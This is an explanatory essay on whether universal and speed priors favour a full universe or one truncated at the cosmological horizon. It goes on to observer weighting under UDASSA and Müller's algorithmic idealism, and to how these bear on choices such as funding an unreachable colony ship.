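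The universe would still have a horizon if it collapsed, because light would cover only a finite distance on the expanding grid before the end. But the collapse would move the horizon, perhaps by a great deal, so a program that contained today's estimate as a fixed number could print wrong data in the distant future.

### Why M over data streams gives no answer

A program for the full world and a program for a world truncated at the horizon print the same data, and M's forecasts depend only on the programs' combined weight. Someone who uses M to predict telescope readings can therefore believe either that the photon survives or that it disappears.

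The forum post *Solomonoff's solipsism* argues for the stronger conclusion that Solomonoff induction gives zero probability to anything beyond the observer's own experience, because every hypothesis is a one-dimensional sequence of states. Commenters reply that a model needn't be a sequence just because its predictions are. A program can contain physical laws, billions of years of history and a camera whose signal becomes the data. It can also predict that the data will stop because the camera is about to break, while the world around it continues.

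This reply shows that M includes large worlds, but not that M supports believing in them. One commenter calls the larger reality an addition to Solomonoff's theory, which is correct for M over data streams. Yudkowsky's argument needs the further assumption that a program's weight is also the probability of the world it computes, which is the assumption behind a prior over world programs.

### Comparing the full world with the truncated one

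Let the full world have a program of l bits that takes t steps to print the observer's data. Suppose truncation adds c bits to the program and divides its running time by r. The three priors then give these weights, ignoring constant factors:

| Prior | Full world | Truncated world | Truncated world is heavier if |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, over world programs | 2^(−l) | 2^(−l−c) | c is negative |
| 2016 variant | 2^(−l)/t | r · 2^(−l−c)/t | c < log₂ r |
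| Schmidhuber's S | 2^(−2l)/t | r · 2^(−2l−2c)/t | 2c < log₂ r |

The speed priors can therefore reverse Yudkowsky's conclusion. The additional rule makes the program longer, but the time it saves can raise the program's prior probability more than the extra bits lower it. The thresholds differ because length counts twice in S but once in the variant that Filan and colleagues proposed in 2016.

The value of r depends on how much of the universe is beyond the horizon. Many cosmologists think that a brief period of rapid expansion, called inflation, came before the hot Big Bang. They measure it in e-folds, each of which multiplies distances by about 2.718. If inflation lasted 60 e-folds longer than needed to produce the region we can observe, the universe could be e^60 times as wide as that region. Its volume would then be e^180, or about 2^260, times as large. If each unit of volume takes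 the same number of steps to compute, r is also about 2^260.

The odds between the two worlds are then as follows.

| Extra bits, c | M | 2016 variant | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Full, by 2^20 | Truncated, by 2^240 | Truncated, by 2^220 |
| 100 | Full, by 2^100 | Truncated, by 2^160 | Truncated, by 2^60 |
| 200 | Full, by 2^200 | Truncated, by 2^60 | Full, by 2^140 |
| 300 | Full, by 2^300 | Full, by 2^40 | Full, by 2^340 |

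For c between 130 and 260, the two speed priors disagree. The result also depends on the reference machine. If the machine has a separate processor for every cell of the world, a larger world takes no longer to compute, so r is about 1 and truncation only adds bits. If the machine squares running times, r becomes 2^520, and S favours the truncated world for any c below 260.

Schmidhuber's argument for the distant apples depends on the length of the theory, but his own prior also penalizes the time needed to compute them. In the same paper, he defends the unobservable branches of Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics because they simplify the theory, although he penalizes the running time of parallel universes when he argues against large quantum computers.

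### The starting state

A model can include extra quarks without a longer description only if a short rule determines where they start. Yudkowsky acknowledges that extra quarks do lengthen the description if the model's predictions depend on listing the exact positions of all its quarks. Some readers objected that a physics simulator always needs such a list, and that the list is as much a part of the program as the laws are.

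A program could generate the starting state with a pseudorandom rule, and then unseen regions would add no bits to its length. It could instead read random bits from its input. As with random measurement results, reading these bits doesn't lower the total weight of all the possible arrangements under M. The same is true under the 2016 variant, apart from the effect of running time.

Under S, the full world's total weight does fall, halving with each random bit in the starting state, so 1,000 random bits in unseen regions lower it by a factor of 2^1,000. This is far more than the factor of 2^260 for running time, and it would decide the question for almost any c. Someone who uses S has to assume that the starting state comes from a short rule or give up nearly all belief in unseen regions.

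### How many bits does truncation take?

A rule that deletes photons has to define the horizon and check each photon against it, which might take hundreds of bits. A program can get the same result with fewer bits by computing cells only when it needs them.

In a one-dimensional world where each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours, the program finds the observer's cell after 1,000 steps by looking up three cells at step 999. Those depend on five cells at step 998, and so on back to 2,001 cells at the start. If the program stores each result to avoid repeating calculations, it computes about a million cells in total. Computing a world of a billion cells forwards for 1,000 steps would take a trillion updates, a million times as many. Without the stored results, the program would need about 3^1,000 calls.

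This program computes only the observer's past light cone and extends it when the next data require more. Its code doesn't specify a horizon, and it would remain correct if dark energy changed and the horizon moved.

The instruction "update every cell, then repeat" is probably a little shorter than "find the neighbours one step earlier, unless their states are already in the table". The difference, c, is plausibly a few dozen bits. With c = 30, M favours the full world by about a billion to one, while the 2016 variant favours the truncated world by a factor of 2^230 and S favours it by a factor of 2^200. On a reference machine that computes things on demand by default, c could be negative, in which case even M would favour the truncated world.

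Cosmologists have used a version of this idea. A galaxy survey records only a past light cone, but an ordinary simulation computes a whole box of space up to the present. *Dynamic Zoom Simulations* (Garaldi, Nori and Baldi, 2020) explains that a fully relativistic simulation can stop computing a particle once that particle leaves the light cone, without affecting the result. But most codes use Newton's law of gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, so distant particles still pull on nearby ones.

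Their method therefore merges groups of particles outside the light cone into single, heavier particles. This halved the computation needed for their largest simulation and changed the results by less than 0.1%. They forecast that larger simulations could run up to five times faster. The savings are modest because the box is only slightly larger than the survey. A simulation of a world with vast unseen regions could omit much more.

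On-demand computing takes little computation only when influences are local. If distant measurement settings affect nearby results, as in Bohmian mechanics, a world program can't simply stop computing the distant laboratory. A program that computes only quantum probabilities avoids this problem, because the probabilities of nearby results don't depend on the distant settings.

### Which region to keep

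The estimate of a few dozen bits assumes that both programs already contain the observer's address, which they need to print the observer's data. A prior over worlds that doesn't pick out an observer gives a different result.

Suppose the full world consists of 2^260 regions with different contents. A program that computes only one of them generally needs about 260 bits to specify which one. If the rest of the truncation code takes another 30 bits, c is 290. The full world then gets 2^30 times as much weight as the single region under the 2016 variant, and 2^320 times as much under S. The number of bits needed to choose a region is about log₂ of the factor by which this choice reduces computation time, so the two effects cancel under the 2016 variant.

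Speed priors over programs that print one observer's data therefore very likely favour truncation, but speed priors over bare worlds probably disfavour it, unless the region we live in is unusually easy to describe.

### A full world computed in a better order

A program can also compute the full world but print the observer's data before it finishes. A speed prior counts only the steps up to when the data appear. If the program alternates steps between the observer's past light cone and the rest of the world, it prints the data in about twice as many steps as the truncated program, so the penalty for computing the rest of the world is one bit instead of 260.

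If this schedule takes 20 bits more code than the truncated program, the truncated world is 2^21 times as likely under the 2016 variant and 2^41 times as likely under S. These odds still strongly favour truncation, but they are far smaller than 2^230 and 2^200, and they hardly depend on the size of the universe.

The result depends on whether the program keeps running after it prints the data. If it runs forever, it will eventually compute everything that the ordinary full-world program computes. In GUESS, the sampling procedure behind S, a run stops when its budget runs out. Computing the rest of the world up to the same age would take a budget about 2^260 times larger, which is correspondingly improbable. Schmidhuber's story of a programmer with limited resources fits the case where the run stops. He also writes that an observer's most likely instances come essentially from the fastest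 way of computing that observer, which would normally leave out everything beyond the horizon.

### A world with infinite space

If space is infinite, the order in which a program updates cells can't be ignored. A program that updates every cell once before starting the second step will never finish the first. It can't print an observer's later data, so it contributes no weight to those data, even under M.

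A program can avoid this by working in stages. In stage n, it computes the first n steps of every cell within n cells of a starting point. The program never finishes, but it eventually computes every step of every cell's history. M doesn't penalize a program for running forever. It may even give an infinite world more weight than a large finite one, because a program for a finite world has to specify where space ends or how it closes on itself. This could take hundreds of bits if the size has no short description.

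Under a speed prior, a program for an infinite world can spend every second step computing the observer's past light cone. Including infinite space then doubles the running time, a penalty of one bit, and requires some scheduling code. If runs stop when a budget is exhausted, however, no run computes all of space, so a completed infinite world has probability zero whatever the value of c.

*Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* describes the other extreme, a "small universe" in which we can see everything there is, including our own galaxy at earlier times. Truncation would save far less there, because no region would be entirely beyond our view. The paper argues that in any larger universe, horizons limit what we can learn by observation about the overall shape of space.

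### Should memory count a little?

Yudkowsky's argument requires a prior that doesn't penalize programs for using memory. Some readers of his essay were willing to drop most of the penalty, but not all of it. The effect of the remaining penalty depends on how quickly a program's weight falls as its memory use grows.

Lloyd estimated that the matter we could have received signals from can store about 10^90 bits, or 2^299. A universe 2^260 times larger would need about 2^559 bits. If weight is inversely proportional to memory, the larger universe loses 260 bits, as it does under a penalty for running time. If weight is inversely proportional to the tenth root of memory, the larger universe loses 26 bits, which is close to the few dozen that truncation might require. If weight is inversely proportional to the logarithm of memory, it loses less than one bit, because 559 is less than twice 299.

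One reader suggested a penalty factor based on log\*, the number of times one has to take a logarithm before the result is at most 1. With base-2 logarithms, log\* is 5 for both universes, so the penalty wouldn't distinguish them. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds if the penalty for memory grows logarithmically or more slowly, but a penalty that grows as a small power of memory can reverse it.

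A memory penalty also applies differently to a single photon than a running-time penalty does. If the penalty depends on the largest amount of memory in use at any one time, deleting a photon after that peak doesn't reduce the penalty unless the program would otherwise exceed that peak later. A memory penalty therefore discourages large worlds better than it justifies deleting objects from a world that already exists.

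Özkural justifies the strict size limit in his volume prior by arguing that no message from beyond the observable universe could have reached us. This argument supports ignoring machines larger than the limit when predicting present data, but not denying that they exist. The limit also grows with time. By Ord's figures, the volume of the observable region will eventually be about 2.5 times what it is now.

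### Does the size of the sky refute speed priors?

A prior that penalizes computation favors a small, short-lived world, but telescopes show ordinary matter equivalent to roughly 10^23 Suns. Some forum commenters conclude that the speed prior must be wrong.

The objection is strongest if our data require a huge computation. If they needed all 10^120 operations in Lloyd's estimate, S would have given data of this kind a total probability of at most about 10^(−120). M gives long computations much more weight than S does, because it ignores running time. Someone who initially thought M and S equally likely to describe how universes arise would then abandon S almost completely.

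But computing our data may take far less work than computing the universe they appear to show. A telescope records little of what happens inside a distant galaxy, so a program could compute the galaxy coarsely and add detail only when someone looks more closely. S predicts a sky that takes little work to compute, and such a sky can still look large.

Suppose one program computes everything in detail, while another computes one solar system in detail and produces the sky by a shortcut. If the work is proportional to mass and the shortcut takes very little time, the second program reduces the work by a factor of 10^23, or about 76 bits. It gets more prior weight under the 2016 variant if the shortcut takes fewer than 76 extra bits of code, and under S if it takes fewer than 38. A convincing shortcut would have to reproduce spectra, exploding stars, gravitational lenses and the neutrinos from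 supernovae, all consistent with one another. It is hard to see how 38 bits could do this, except by running the same physical laws at a lower resolution.

Each time a new instrument finds detailed, lawful behaviour in distant objects, we therefore gain some evidence against S as an account of where universes come from. This evidence is weaker than the factor of 10^120 suggests, because nobody knows the fastest way to compute the data.

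To forecast with S, we use Bayes' rule to remove every program that fails to print the observed sky, then predict with those that remain. The error bounds still hold for sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time, even if the first observation was surprising.

### Do conservation laws settle it?

Yudkowsky also argues that a disappearing photon would violate the conservation of energy and the second law of thermodynamics, under which entropy doesn't decrease in a closed system. Some readers replied that these laws rest on observations, and that nobody could observe this violation.

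In a truncated world, energy is conserved at every event that the program computes. A photon that crosses the horizon carries its energy with it, and no instrument inside ever detects a deficit. The entropy that leaves with the photon doesn't make anything inside more orderly either. The observations fit a conservation law that holds everywhere just as well as one that holds only inside the horizon. We prefer the law that holds everywhere because it is simpler, so conservation adds nothing to the argument from program length.

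Even in the full world, expanding space stretches the photon's wavelength, which reduces the energy that observers moving with the expansion would measure. General relativity conserves energy locally, but it doesn't provide a fixed total energy for an expanding universe.

### Existence relative to an observer

Another of Yudkowsky's critics held that a thing exists only relative to what it interacts with. On this view, when the photon passes beyond reach, it stops existing relative to Yudkowsky, because it is no longer in the set of things, closed under interaction, that includes him.

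A set that includes us and everything linked to us through chains of causally connected places would also include things beyond our horizon. Ord points out that such a chain links any two locations, even if they share neither a past nor a future. A galaxy halfway along the photon's path, for example, might interact both with us and with things we can never reach.

The critic could drop the closed set and define existence separately for each observer. Astronomers in that halfway galaxy would then be right to say the photon exists while we would be right to say it doesn't. This is consistent, but it changes the meaning of "exists" to "can still affect me". We can still ask whether the laws that describe our surroundings also describe what happens to the photon, and the answer matters to anyone deciding whether to launch a colony ship that can never report back.

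### Are a program's internal steps real?

A more general criticism of both Yudkowsky's conclusion and its reversal is that a method can predict well without its internal steps corresponding to anything in the world. For example, an astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse from a formula without computing the Moon's position on each day before it, but this doesn't mean the Moon was absent on those days.

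The on-demand program may be a shortcut of this kind, since it applies the same local law as the full program to fewer cells. If the hypothesis is the law itself, and the law is taken to hold everywhere, then it implies that the photon survives, and skipping the photon only saves computation. Truncation is a rival hypothesis only if the program's computation makes the world exist. Schmidhuber assumes this when he supposes that a computer produces our universe. Yudkowsky's argument relies only on the law and its implications.

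For someone who believes our world is a simulation, the builders' resources are relevant evidence. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to our world being a simulation on limited hardware, and thinks 90% of such simulations delete whatever can no longer affect their inhabitants. That person should give deletion a probability of at least 0.9%, even if the program for an unsimulated universe would need hundreds of extra bits to delete anything. Programs like the one Garaldi and colleagues wrote are some evidence for the 90% estimate, but they don't affect the 1% estimate.

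*Law without law* (2017) starts with observers instead of a world. It uses universal induction to determine what an observer in a given state will experience next, then examines why the observer seems to live in an external world with simple laws. On this approach, neither the photon beyond the horizon nor the Moon has its own program to keep it in existence.

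## How much weight does each observer get, wherever it is?

A program for a full world and a program for a truncated world both need an observer's address to print that observer's data. The two addresses are about equally long, so they cancel out when we compare the worlds for the same observer. They don't cancel when we compare different observers, because some may be much easier to find than others.

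### Weighing moments of experience

On a mailing list in the late 1990s, Wei Dai proposed a rule for comparing observers. The cryptographer Hal Finney wrote it up in *UD + ASSA* (2005). The rule is now known as UDASSA, for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption".

The universal distribution is the finite-pattern counterpart of the Solomonoff prior, and gives a pattern of complexity K a probability of roughly 2^(−K). UDASSA applies this distribution to observer-moments, which are slices of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Under UDASSA, you reason as if your present moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, weighted by these probabilities.

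Finney admits that the rule seems to imply you might be a table or the number 3, because these have very short programs. He responds by comparing only patterns that are roughly similar to humans in nature and complexity.

A program could print an observer-moment by containing all its details, but Finney suspects that most of the weight comes from programs with two parts. One computes a universe in which observers evolve, and the other finds the observer and prints the result. Suppose a moment contains 10^15 bits of detail, while computing a deterministic universe takes 1,000 bits and locating the observer takes 600. The two-part program is then 1,600 bits long, compared with about 10^15 for the direct one.

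### Dividing a world's weight

Suppose a world has a program of K bits and contains N observers who are equally easy to address. Telling N observers apart takes log₂ N bits, so each observer's weight is

2^(−K) · 2^(−log₂ N) = 2^(−K)/N.

Together they have a weight of 2^(−K), however many there are.

An address could also be a position in space and time. Picking out one cubic metre and one second from the history of the observable universe takes about 326 bits. If the whole universe is 2^260 times larger, an address in it takes about 586 bits. Yudkowsky was right that extra space need not lengthen the world program, but it does lengthen the address.

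Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, credits Dai with an equivalent formula: a universe contributes to an observer-moment its weight times the fraction of its resources that the moment uses. Finney predicts from this that the universe should not be much bigger than it has to be for humans to exist. That follows only if bigger universes have a lower density of observers. If the density stays the same, doubling a universe's size halves each observer's weight but doubles the number of observers, so their total weight is unchanged.

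The formula doesn't include signals or light cones, so someone beyond our cosmological horizon has the same weight as someone on Earth if both have 586-bit addresses, even though neither can ever affect the other. The only distance that matters is the distance from the origin of the program's coordinates. If that origin is far beyond our horizon, people within 10^20 metres of it have addresses about 60 bits shorter than people 10^26 metres from it, so each person in the nearer group has about 10^18 times as much weight.

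### Why a theory of everything needs the observer's location

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, reached a similar two-part measure by asking when a theory of everything is useful. His extreme example is the string of binary numbers written one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). A very short program prints this string, which contains every finite string, including a full record of our universe. Hutter calls this a theory of nothing, because we can't predict anything from it without knowing where our universe's record is, and specifying that position takes about as many bits as the record itself.

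His remedy is to add the observer's location to the theory, which makes it a "complete" theory of everything. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) summarises the criterion as minimising the combined length of the theory and the location. The next table applies this criterion to four theories with illustrative lengths, using Lloyd's figure of 10^90 bits for the record of the universe.

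| Theory | Program, in bits | Location, in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universe with simple laws | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| All computable universes | 100 | 1,600 | 1,700 |
| All binary numbers in order | 100 | about 10^90 | about 10^90 |
| A list of the observer's data | about 10^15 | 0 | about 10^15 |

The theory that every computable universe exists does almost as well as ordinary physics, but only because we have to write down our universe's program to locate ourselves in it. Hutter concludes that the theory gains us little.

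We can count bits the same way in the history of astronomy. When Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre, it became one of eight planets, and saying which one takes three bits. Picking the Sun out of 100 billion stars takes about 37 bits. Simpler laws save more bits than these additions use. In Lee Smolin's theory, black holes produce new universes with different properties, so a universe like ours exists somewhere. The theory predicts our constants of nature only if we also specify which universe we are in, so it is an improvement only if that takes fewer bits than listing the constants.

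### Equal people with unequal addresses

The formula 2^(−K)/N fails in an infinite world, because infinitely many equal weights add up to zero or infinity. A prefix-free code avoids this by giving later positions longer addresses, so the weights of all the addresses add up to at most one even if the world never ends. With the code from Lang's introduction, which puts a number's length before the number, a moment 10^55 steps after the start of the world has a 200-bit address.

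This also helps with Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form from random fluctuations, with false memories. In some models of the universe, they far outnumber brains that evolved. But if chance produces a brain in your present state at only one position in 2^(10^15), all such brains together have about 2^(−10^15) of the world's weight, however long the world lasts. An evolved brain with a 600-bit address has far more weight. Its details also depend partly on chance, but much less than a Boltzmann brain's do.

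The drawback is that people in identical situations get unequal weights. Suppose two people wake up in identical rooms, numbered 1 and 2 on the outside, and a program finds them by number. In Lang's code, the number 1 takes four bits and the number 2 takes seven, so each person should be 8/9 sure of being in room 1. By those odds, a bet that pays $10 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 has an expected gain of about $1.11 for each of them, but if both take it, they lose $60 in total.

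Room numbers stand in here for whatever feature actually gives some people shorter addresses. An infinite world requires some such feature, and it has no obvious bearing on who you are likely to be. Some supporters reply that the weights measure how much they care about each observer, but caring about people according to such a feature is also strange.

### Copies, thick computers and landmarks

In UDASSA, exact copies of an observer-moment add to its weight. If two places in a world contain the same observer-moment and have equally long addresses, the moment has twice the weight it would have if only one of them contained it.

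Suppose a computer two atoms thick runs a simulated mind and can be split into two working computers, each one atom thick. If splitting it creates a second mind, that mind should appear at some moment, but any choice of moment seems arbitrary. This problem disappears when positions serve as addresses, because each layer already has an address that leads to the mind. The thick computer therefore has double weight from the start, and splitting it doesn't change that weight.

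However, a simulated person should then dislike being moved to a thinner computer as much as a 50% chance of being shut down, even though they wouldn't feel the move. A different kind of address avoids this result. A program could find the computer once and then follow it through time. The program would stay almost the same length if the computer lost a layer, but would need one more bit if the computer split, to specify which half to follow. Whether thickness matters therefore depends on which kind of address is shorter.

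An observer's weight may also depend on how close they are to a landmark. If an address can start from an easily described object, locating people near it may take fewer bits, and saving 20 bits gives someone about a million times more weight. Anyone who sent copies of themselves all over the universe should then expect to wake up near a landmark. The effect may be small in practice, because a program would have to define "supermassive black hole" and then specify one of the billions of them.

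### Many worlds and long addresses

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. An address then has to specify the branch, which takes one bit for each event with two equally likely results. After a million such events, an observer in one branch has 2^(−1,000,000) of the world's weight.

Finney, who credits this objection to Dai too, thought it was serious. He suggested that most of our weight may come from universes with a single history, where a short pseudorandom generator like the one Schmidhuber predicted produces the quantum results. Those universes need no branch addresses. Everything that looks like chance, including which people were born, would then follow from a small seed that existed before the Big Bang.

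This argument compares the weights of particular people. As with random measurement results under M, the weights of all the branches add up to the weight of the whole many-worlds program. A universe with a 500-bit generator has 2^(−500) times that weight. Someone who knows only that quantum results look random should therefore expect to be in one of the branches. Finney's conclusion would follow if our results had a short description, but nobody has found one.

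The address must also include a rule for weighting branches. Quantum mechanics gives each branch an amplitude, and experiments show that a branch's probability is proportional to the square of its amplitude. With amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6, the probabilities are 64% and 36%. Weighting by the amplitudes themselves would give about 57% and 43%. The squares always add up to the same total as the quantum state changes, while a rule without squares would have to rescale the weights at every moment. The squaring rule is therefore a simple hypothesis that fits the data, but that doesn't mean it follows from UDASSA.

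### Which address is shortest?

Suppose a world contains one person if a coin lands heads, and two people with identical experiences if it lands tails. If a program finds people by a room number of fixed length, all three possible people have equal weight, and a person in this world should think heads has a probability of one third. If the program instead lists everyone in the world and picks one at random, the two people share the weight that the one person would have had, and the probability is one half. Philosophers have defended both answers. UDASSA gives the answer of whichever program is shorter, but nobody knows which one that is. A difference of ten bits would favor the shorter program's answer by about a thousand to one.

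Finney also predicts that the future will not contain vastly more people than are alive today. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If programs pick people from a complete list, each person in a world where humanity ends after 2 × 10^20 people has a billionth of the weight of each person in an equally simple world where it ends after 200 billion. The odds are then a billion to one in favour of the shorter future. If an address is instead a person's birth number in a prefix-free code, our addresses are equally long in both worlds, and the prediction no longer follows.

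A shortest program may not have separate parts for the laws of physics and the observer's location. For example, the bits that describe the laws could also serve as a coordinate, which would make one arbitrary place extremely easy to find.

All of this depends on the choice of universal machine, because an observer's weight is a single number and changing the machine can alter it by as much as the constant in the invariance theorem. Finney hoped that one machine would eventually turn out to be the obvious choice, but admitted that this might sound unlikely.

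UDASSA also doesn't connect one moment to the next. Suppose someone copies you and then copies the copy. UDASSA gives each of the three people a weight, but no probability that you will become any of them. It therefore doesn't determine whether your chance of remaining the original is one half, from following the splits in order, or one third, from counting the people at the end.

### Starting from the observer's state

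The physicist Markus Müller has developed a theory in which the transition from one moment to the next is fundamental. In *Law without law*, an observer state is a finite bit string that contains everything the observer remembers and perceives, consciously or not. The postulate is that universal induction determines what comes next. A state x becomes either x0 or x1, and the chance of a 1 is

M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

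The formula includes no world or physical law. The chances are not anyone's beliefs either. In Müller's example, an insect walking over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling, even if it is too simple to expect anything. Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) treats this approach as the simplest version of a broader theory, which could use other kinds of state and other methods of induction.

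Unlike UDASSA, Müller's theory does not fix a universal machine. A claim counts as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. This makes the theory less arbitrary than UDASSA, but also less informative. Different machines can give almost any probability for a single step, so the theory mainly makes predictions about the long run.

### How a lawful world appears

Regularities tend to last under this postulate. Suppose a program can test whether a state has some property, such as containing at least 90% ones, and every state with the property has a possible next state that also has it. Then some computable sequence passes the test forever. By dominance, M assigns that sequence at least a fixed positive probability c, so the chance of passing at every step is at least c. The chances of failing at each step, given success so far, therefore add up to at most −ln c over all steps.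 If the test has a 100-bit program, this bound is about 69, ignoring a constant that depends on the machine.

Müller's main theorem extends this to laws that involve chance. For any computable probability distribution μ, the observer's chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). The proof uses two facts from Solomonoff's theory. If μ generated the data, M's forecasts would converge to μ with probability one. By dominance, any set of sequences with probability one under μ has probability at least 2^(−K(μ)) under M.

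Once the chances have converged, the observer can predict them with a short program for μ. The program starts in a simple state and runs step by step using random bits, and the observer's data are a small part of what it computes. Müller identifies this computation with the external world and its simple starting state with the Big Bang. On this view, the world is a very good tool for predicting the observer's experiences but doesn't produce them.

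A program for μ has to specify both the world and the observer's place in it, so it includes an address, as in UDASSA. For a world of K bits with N equally addressable observers, K(μ) is about K + log₂ N, so the theorem's bound is again 2^(−K)/N.

The theorem doesn't by itself explain why we see planets instead of noise. Fair coin flips also have a very short program, so the theorem guarantees a much higher chance of pure noise than of a world with 1,000 bits of physics. To explain the planets, Müller has to start from states that already contain a rich record, much as Finney considers only patterns of human complexity. Müller also says he doesn't know whether convergence to some computable distribution is certain.

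### When do two observers share a world?

Suppose Alice's chances have converged to those of a simple world, and she meets Bob in it. A program can read Bob's state out of that world, as Hutter's observer location does. Alice's world then gives one set of probabilities for what Bob will see next, which Müller calls third-person probabilities. Universal induction on Bob's own state gives a second set, the first-person probabilities, and by the postulate these are Bob's actual chances.

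Even if Alice is almost certain to see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow, it doesn't immediately follow that Bob will experience a sunrise. Müller proves that Alice's probabilities for what she will see happen to Bob and Bob's probabilities for what he will experience converge as Bob's state grows. Alice's probabilities are computable, so universal induction eventually learns them from Bob's record. If a program for them has 1,600 bits, Solomonoff's bound limits the expected total of the squared differences to about 555, ignoring the constant. A human memory contains far more than 1,600 bits, so Alice and Bob share a world in the sense that their probabilities nearly agree for almost everything that happens to Bob.

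The proof assumes that Bob's record grows forever and never loses anything. The two accounts can also differ if Bob's state is much simpler than the program for the third-person probabilities, because his state then contains too little information to determine Alice's world. Müller first called such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie" but now prefers "changeling", because there is no reason to think that the person Alice meets lacks consciousness.

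A complex observer can become a changeling if someone interferes with its world. *Algorithmic Idealism* gives the example of a simulation containing a person called Charlie. If you suddenly place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house, the Charlie on your screen will almost certainly be astonished. But her state just before the rabbit appeared contained no sign of it, so she herself will probably still experience an ordinary day. If describing the rabbit's arrival takes 500 extra bits, the chance that she experiences it is roughly 2^(−500). By the same reasoning, shutting down the simulation removes Charlie from your world but doesn't end her experiences.

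Müller finds some support for observer-dependent facts in a theorem that Bong and colleagues published in 2020. If quantum mechanics applies to whole observers, at least one of three assumptions is false: that influences are local, that experimenters can choose their settings freely, and that an observed event is a fact for everyone. Müller gives up the last of these, which the theorem allows but doesn't require.

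### Do copies matter?

Suppose a brain on Earth and a Boltzmann brain are in the same state. Someone who accepts UDASSA can ask which brain they are, and compare the two addresses to answer. For Müller, the question has no answer, because the observer is the state itself, which both brains contain. He instead asks what induction predicts from that state, and a memory full of orderly days on Earth makes another such day very likely. *Algorithmic Idealism* concludes that the number of Boltzmann brains is irrelevant.

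This conclusion seems too strong. M is a sum over programs, and some of them compute a world and then pick out a copy of the observer. Copies can therefore affect the chances through their share of the addresses, as they do in UDASSA. For Boltzmann brains, this share is negligible, so the two theories agree about what to expect.

Simulations are a harder case. Müller argues that even if simulated people far outnumber others, you should not expect the Moon to vanish and the simulation's creator to appear. But if most of the easily found copies of your state were in simulations about to be interrupted, induction itself would make an interruption likely. Nobody knows enough about the copies' addresses to say whether this is so.

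These claims also seem hard to test. *Algorithmic idealism*, the slides of a talk by Müller, describes a laboratory that duplicates a woman named Freya, asks both copies which side of the room they are on, and destroys the one that answers more slowly. The survivor will report being on one side or the other whatever Freya should have expected beforehand, so outsiders learn nothing about whose prediction was right. Müller calls this a private experiment and argues that a theory that succeeds in public experiments deserves some trust in private ones. However, anyone who accepts UDASSA can use the same universal induction for public experiments, so success there doesn't favour either theory.

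Müller's theory is also unfinished. Observer states in the current model only get longer, but people forget, which he calls the erasure problem. He hasn't solved it, so he makes no definite claim about what an observer should expect at death, when most of their state may be erased.

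## What follows for choices whose effects can never be observed?

Someone who only wants to predict telescope data never has to choose between a full world and a truncated one, but someone who has to act may be unable to avoid the choice. In an example Yudkowsky added to his 2008 essay, a ship leaves at nearly the speed of light for a distant supercluster of galaxies. By the time its passengers have built a colony, the expansion of space has accelerated too much for them ever to send a message back. People on Earth have to decide whether to pay for the ship purely for the sake of the people who will live in the colony.

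### Same forecasts, different choices

Suppose two mission planners, Ana and Ben, are deciding whether to launch a colony ship and agree that only two programs fit the data so far. One computes the full world, and the other computes a truncated world in which the ship disappears when it crosses their cosmological horizon. Ana gives the full world a probability of 99.9%, and Ben gives it 0.1%. The colony would have 100,000 people, but the money for the ship could instead save 1,000 lives on Earth. Ana expects 99,900 settlers and launches, while Ben expects 100 and saves the lives on Earth. They forecast the same observations, so nothing either of them sees later can show who was right.

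Universal priors can disagree far more than this. The next table assumes a colony of 10 billion people and reuses the earlier example, where truncation takes 30 extra bits of code and makes the computation 2^260 times shorter. The last column allows for a program that alternates between computing the observer's past light cone and computing the rest of the world, and keeps running after it has printed the observer's data.

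| Prior | Expected settlers, ordinary full-world program | Expected settlers, alternating program |
|---|---|---|
| M, over world programs | about 10 billion | about 10 billion |
| 2016 variant | 6 × 10^(−60) | about 4,800 |
| S | 6 × 10^(−51) | 0.005 |

Under the 2016 variant, the ship is worth 1,000 lives if the alternating program keeps running and almost nothing if it stops, although the forecasts are the same either way.

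Each truncated world also fits only one observer. A passenger's horizon includes the colony but eventually excludes the Earth. If one friend leaves for the colony, the other stays on Earth, and both use a speed prior over their own data, each should expect the other to disappear.

The same reasoning applies to events after a person's death. A program that computes only what that person's data require never computes those events, so anyone who refuses to fund the ship for this reason should also see no point in making a will. We could avoid this by using a whole civilisation's data instead, but the prior doesn't determine whose data to use.

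Ana and Ben's disagreement matters only because they value the settlers themselves. An agent such as AIXI, which maximizes a reward signal in its own data, would make the same choice in both worlds.

### Existence or caring?

*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (Dai, 2009) considers several meanings for the weights a universal prior gives to worlds. On one reading, they measure how real each world is. On another, all possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much a person cares about each.

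Choices alone can't reveal which reading someone accepts, because expected utility depends only on weight multiplied by value. Doubling a world's weight and halving the value of everything in it changes no decision. Ben might refuse to launch because he thinks the settlers barely exist, or because he hardly cares about them.

The readings differ in what counts as a reason. If weights measure existence, Ben could be wrong about the settlers, and Schmidhuber's story about a programmer with limited resources is relevant evidence. If weights measure caring, that story is not obviously relevant to the decision. It would be strange to care less about people because their world takes longer to compute, so the caring reading gives little support to speed priors.

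Dai leans towards caring because every universal prior depends on a choice of universal machine, and a state of total ignorance shouldn't favour one machine over another. An arbitrary choice is less of a problem among values than among beliefs. Dai concedes that this may just add another hard problem to the many people already have about values.

One commenter asks why, on this view, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes well for us. Dai replies that people's actual values aren't like that. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not spend all their money on lottery tickets, so they must already care more about simple worlds. This plausibly describes people, but it doesn't show that they ought to care in proportion to 2^(−length).

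### Choosing for distant counterparts

A distant computation may also run the same decision procedure as the agent. No signal passes between them, but if they reason in exactly the same way, they will reach the same decision. Dai's updateless decision theory fits well with the caring reading. Under this theory, an agent should choose the best policy for all the places where its decision procedure runs.

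In *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen considers a world that is equally likely to contain one person or two, where everyone may bet on which. Someone who counts each person's winnings equally should accept odds of up to 2:1 on the two-person world, because two people collect if that bet wins.

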